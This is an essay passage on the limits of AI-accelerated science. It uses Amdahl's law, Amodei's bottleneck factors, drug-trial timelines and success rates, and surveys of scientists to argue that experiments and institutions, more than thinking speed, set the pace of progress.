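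Kelly argues convincingly against the idea of instant progress, but scientists have not yet drawn every useful conclusion from what they have published. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off blood to the fingers, tend to have unusually thick blood. Apparently nobody had connected the two. Swanson got the idea of using fish oil as a treatment by reading, but testing it still required a trial. A small one later found that fish oil helped some patients.

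Computer engineers use a formula for this kind of limit, known as Amdahl's law. If thinking takes a share s of a project's time and becomes k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k).

Suppose that thinking takes two years of a ten-year project, so s, the share of time spent thinking, is 0.2. If thinking becomes ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.8 + 0.02) = 1.22, and the project takes 8.2 years. If thinking takes no time at all, the speed-up is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the project still takes eight years.

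Planning can take up a small share of a research project's time. According to Inc. Russia, Google DeepMind and the Polish start-up Molecule.one recently used AI to develop a new way of making carbon–carbon bonds, which are useful in drugs. The AI planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and a robotic laboratory carried them out. The whole project took 31 days, so faster planning could have saved at most half an hour.

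However, the formula assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, and better thinking can also reduce that work. In the chemistry project, most of the first reactions gave poor results. Chemists then identified incompatible starting materials and helped correct the conditions, and the project eventually produced 52 compounds. A planner who had seen these problems at the start would have needed fewer experiments.

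If each candidate works with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of attempts before one succeeds is 1/p. Doubling p from 10% to 20% cuts the expected number from ten to five. Suppose the other eight years of the ten-year project are spent testing candidates one after another. Halving the attempts cuts those eight years to four, so the project takes six years even if nobody thinks faster. This saves four years, more than infinitely fast thought did. *TasteVal* found an advantage of this kind in AI research, where a model reached the experts' results with less than half the computing time.

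*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) likewise argues that, even where physical experiments set the pace of science in general, AI can improve the next experiment by comparing far more past results with the competing hypotheses than any one person could. How much time this saves depends on whether the experiments have to run one after another. If a laboratory can test all ten candidates at once, narrowing them to five saves money but doesn't produce an answer sooner.

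### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects a great deal from intelligence but has also described its limits in detail. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. In the same way, Amodei proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He lists five factors that can limit the benefit:

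- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict much further ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
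- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei rejects both the view that superintelligence would transform the world in days and the view that it would add very little. He expects factors other than intelligence to limit progress at first. He considers only physical laws completely fixed, and expects the other limits to matter less as AI finds ways around them. For example, biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals.

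Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. He points out that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, on modest budgets, and that many could have been made years earlier. Amodei calls his predictions guesses, and he runs a company that sells AI. Repeated discoveries may also reflect a well-equipped laboratory as much as talent.

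Amodei's example of the gene-editing method CRISPR supports his argument less than he suggests. He says that scientists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. But the researchers who noticed the repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987 did not know what they were for. In 2005 several groups reported that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria from infection, and in 2012 researchers showed that they could direct it to cut DNA at a chosen place. A cleverer biologist might have saved several of those years, but nobody could have spotted the match with viruses until researchers had sequenced enough of them.

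### Drug development

Drug development is a good test of both calculations because companies keep records of how long each stage takes and how many drugs fail. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe. Phase II gives the first real evidence of whether it works, and Phase III checks this in large groups of patients. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, published average times and success rates for 2011 to 2020. The last two columns are calculated from its figures.

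| Stage | Years | Share that pass | Candidates tested per approved drug | The same, if Phase II success doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 | 52% | 12.7 | 6.4 |
| Phase II | 3.6 | 29% | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Phase III | 3.3 | 58% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 | 91% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Only about 8% of the drugs that enter Phase I reach patients, and those that do take 10.5 years to get there. If discovery and laboratory work take five years before Phase I, eliminating that time with AI would cut the total from 15.5 years to 10.5, making the process less than 1.5 times as fast. Even this estimate is too high, because much of the early work consists of experiments on cells and animals.

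A better choice of drugs would achieve much more. If twice as many candidates passed Phase II, the same number of Phase I and Phase II trials would produce twice as many new medicines, although companies would have to pay for twice as many Phase III trials. Patients as a whole would gain a lot. But each medicine would still take 10.5 years, since companies already test many drugs at the same time, so a patient waiting for one particular drug would gain almost nothing.

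Early results for drugs discovered with AI are mixed. Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 21 of 24 such drugs had passed Phase I, far above the usual 52%, but only 4 of 10 had passed Phase II. Even if the true Phase II success rate were the usual 29%, at least four of ten drugs would pass by chance about a third of the time. If only the Phase I improvement is real, the share of drugs entering trials that reach patients would rise from 8% to about 13%. That would be a useful gain, but it would not address the main cause of failure, which is that too many drugs are safe but ineffective.

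Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reported in September 2026 that AI had advanced drug discovery far less than it had advanced mathematics. This is limited evidence against AI, because we can learn very little about what recent AI can do from the drugs approved in 2026. An average successful drug that entered Phase I in 2022 will not be approved until about 2032.

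### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Scientists' reports suggest that AI has sped up some parts of research more than others. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as physical experiments or data collection.

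Checking AI's work uses up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on verification. Spending exactly a quarter would reduce a saving of seven hours to a little over five. In laboratory sciences, checking the model's output means doing the experiment, as Gamble (2026) points out in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. To check a prediction of what a protein does, a scientist has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

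Hall notes that the researchers recruited the surveyed scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and nobody assessed whether the hypotheses waiting to be tested were any good.

R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a similar pattern from a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance. 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, compared with 1% in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living material. Regulatory approval evidently involves a good deal of paperwork that AI can speed up. But the Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that laboratory robots can mostly do only some kinds of chemistry experiment, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

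Extra hypotheses can still be useful when the backlog is growing, because a laboratory with more ideas can be choosier about which to test. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes scientists selecting ideas by weighing how plausible each one is, what it would cost to test and how much the result would reduce uncertainty.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, ten of which would work, and can test only ten. If it chooses at random, it can expect one success. Now suppose someone rates the ideas who, when shown a good one and a bad one, would pick the good one 77% of the time. The leaders of medical trials were this accurate at telling successful trials from failures. If the ratings of good and bad ideas follow bell curves of equal width, testing the ten highest-rated ideas would yield about 3.4 successes. With 60% accuracy, it would yield about 1.7. Better judgement could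 therefore double the laboratory's successes without extra experiments. It is uncertain whether AI has such judgement, and Gamble reports that about half of the scientists said AI was pushing them towards safer projects.

### Redesigning the work

Even a successful experiment has little effect until people use the result. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also doubted that AI would do much better than trained forecasters, argued in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI adoption in risky work lags far behind invention. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

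Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) extend the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. They criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They accept that clinical trials are the bottleneck for new drugs, but they think the useful work starts with asking how to make trials faster and whether computer simulations could replace some of them.

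The economist Paul David showed that American factories took about 40 years to get large productivity gains from electric motors. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the building around the flow of work. Part of the delay came from a lack of imagination, and greater intelligence might have shortened that part. But owners also waited because their old factories were still sound and not yet worth replacing.

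People who expect more from AI reply that redesigning work is itself a task for intelligence. In a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, a commenter criticises even Amodei for assuming that AI's effects will eventually run up against other limits, and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of his bottlenecks are unavoidable. That shows only that the limits are uncertain. A stronger version of the reply gives specific ways to shorten delays. For example, the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients. Researchers can also find earlier signs of success. In the 1990s, once doctors could measure the amount of HIV in the blood, companies could show within months that a drug was working, without waiting to see which patients developed AIDS.

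The Covid-19 vaccines show how far determined people can shorten a schedule. Moderna finalised its vaccine's design two days after Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Years of earlier research made the quick design possible. But most of the time saved in testing came from decisions that had little to do with cleverness. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped trial phases, and regulators examined results as they arrived. The virus was also spreading so fast that a trial of 30,000 people had enough infections to give a result within a few months.

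The usual ten years can therefore be shortened, but even an adviser who knew exactly how would need a government willing to pay and a regulator willing to accept the risk. AI could make their agreement easier to get by finding cheaper or safer designs, and a good enough argument may persuade some officials. Computer simulations of trials would save the most time, but regulators would first want to see them correctly predict the results of real trials. Developers can test the simulations against finished trials, but a new kind of drug has none, so the first few drugs of that kind would still have to go through trials at the old speed.
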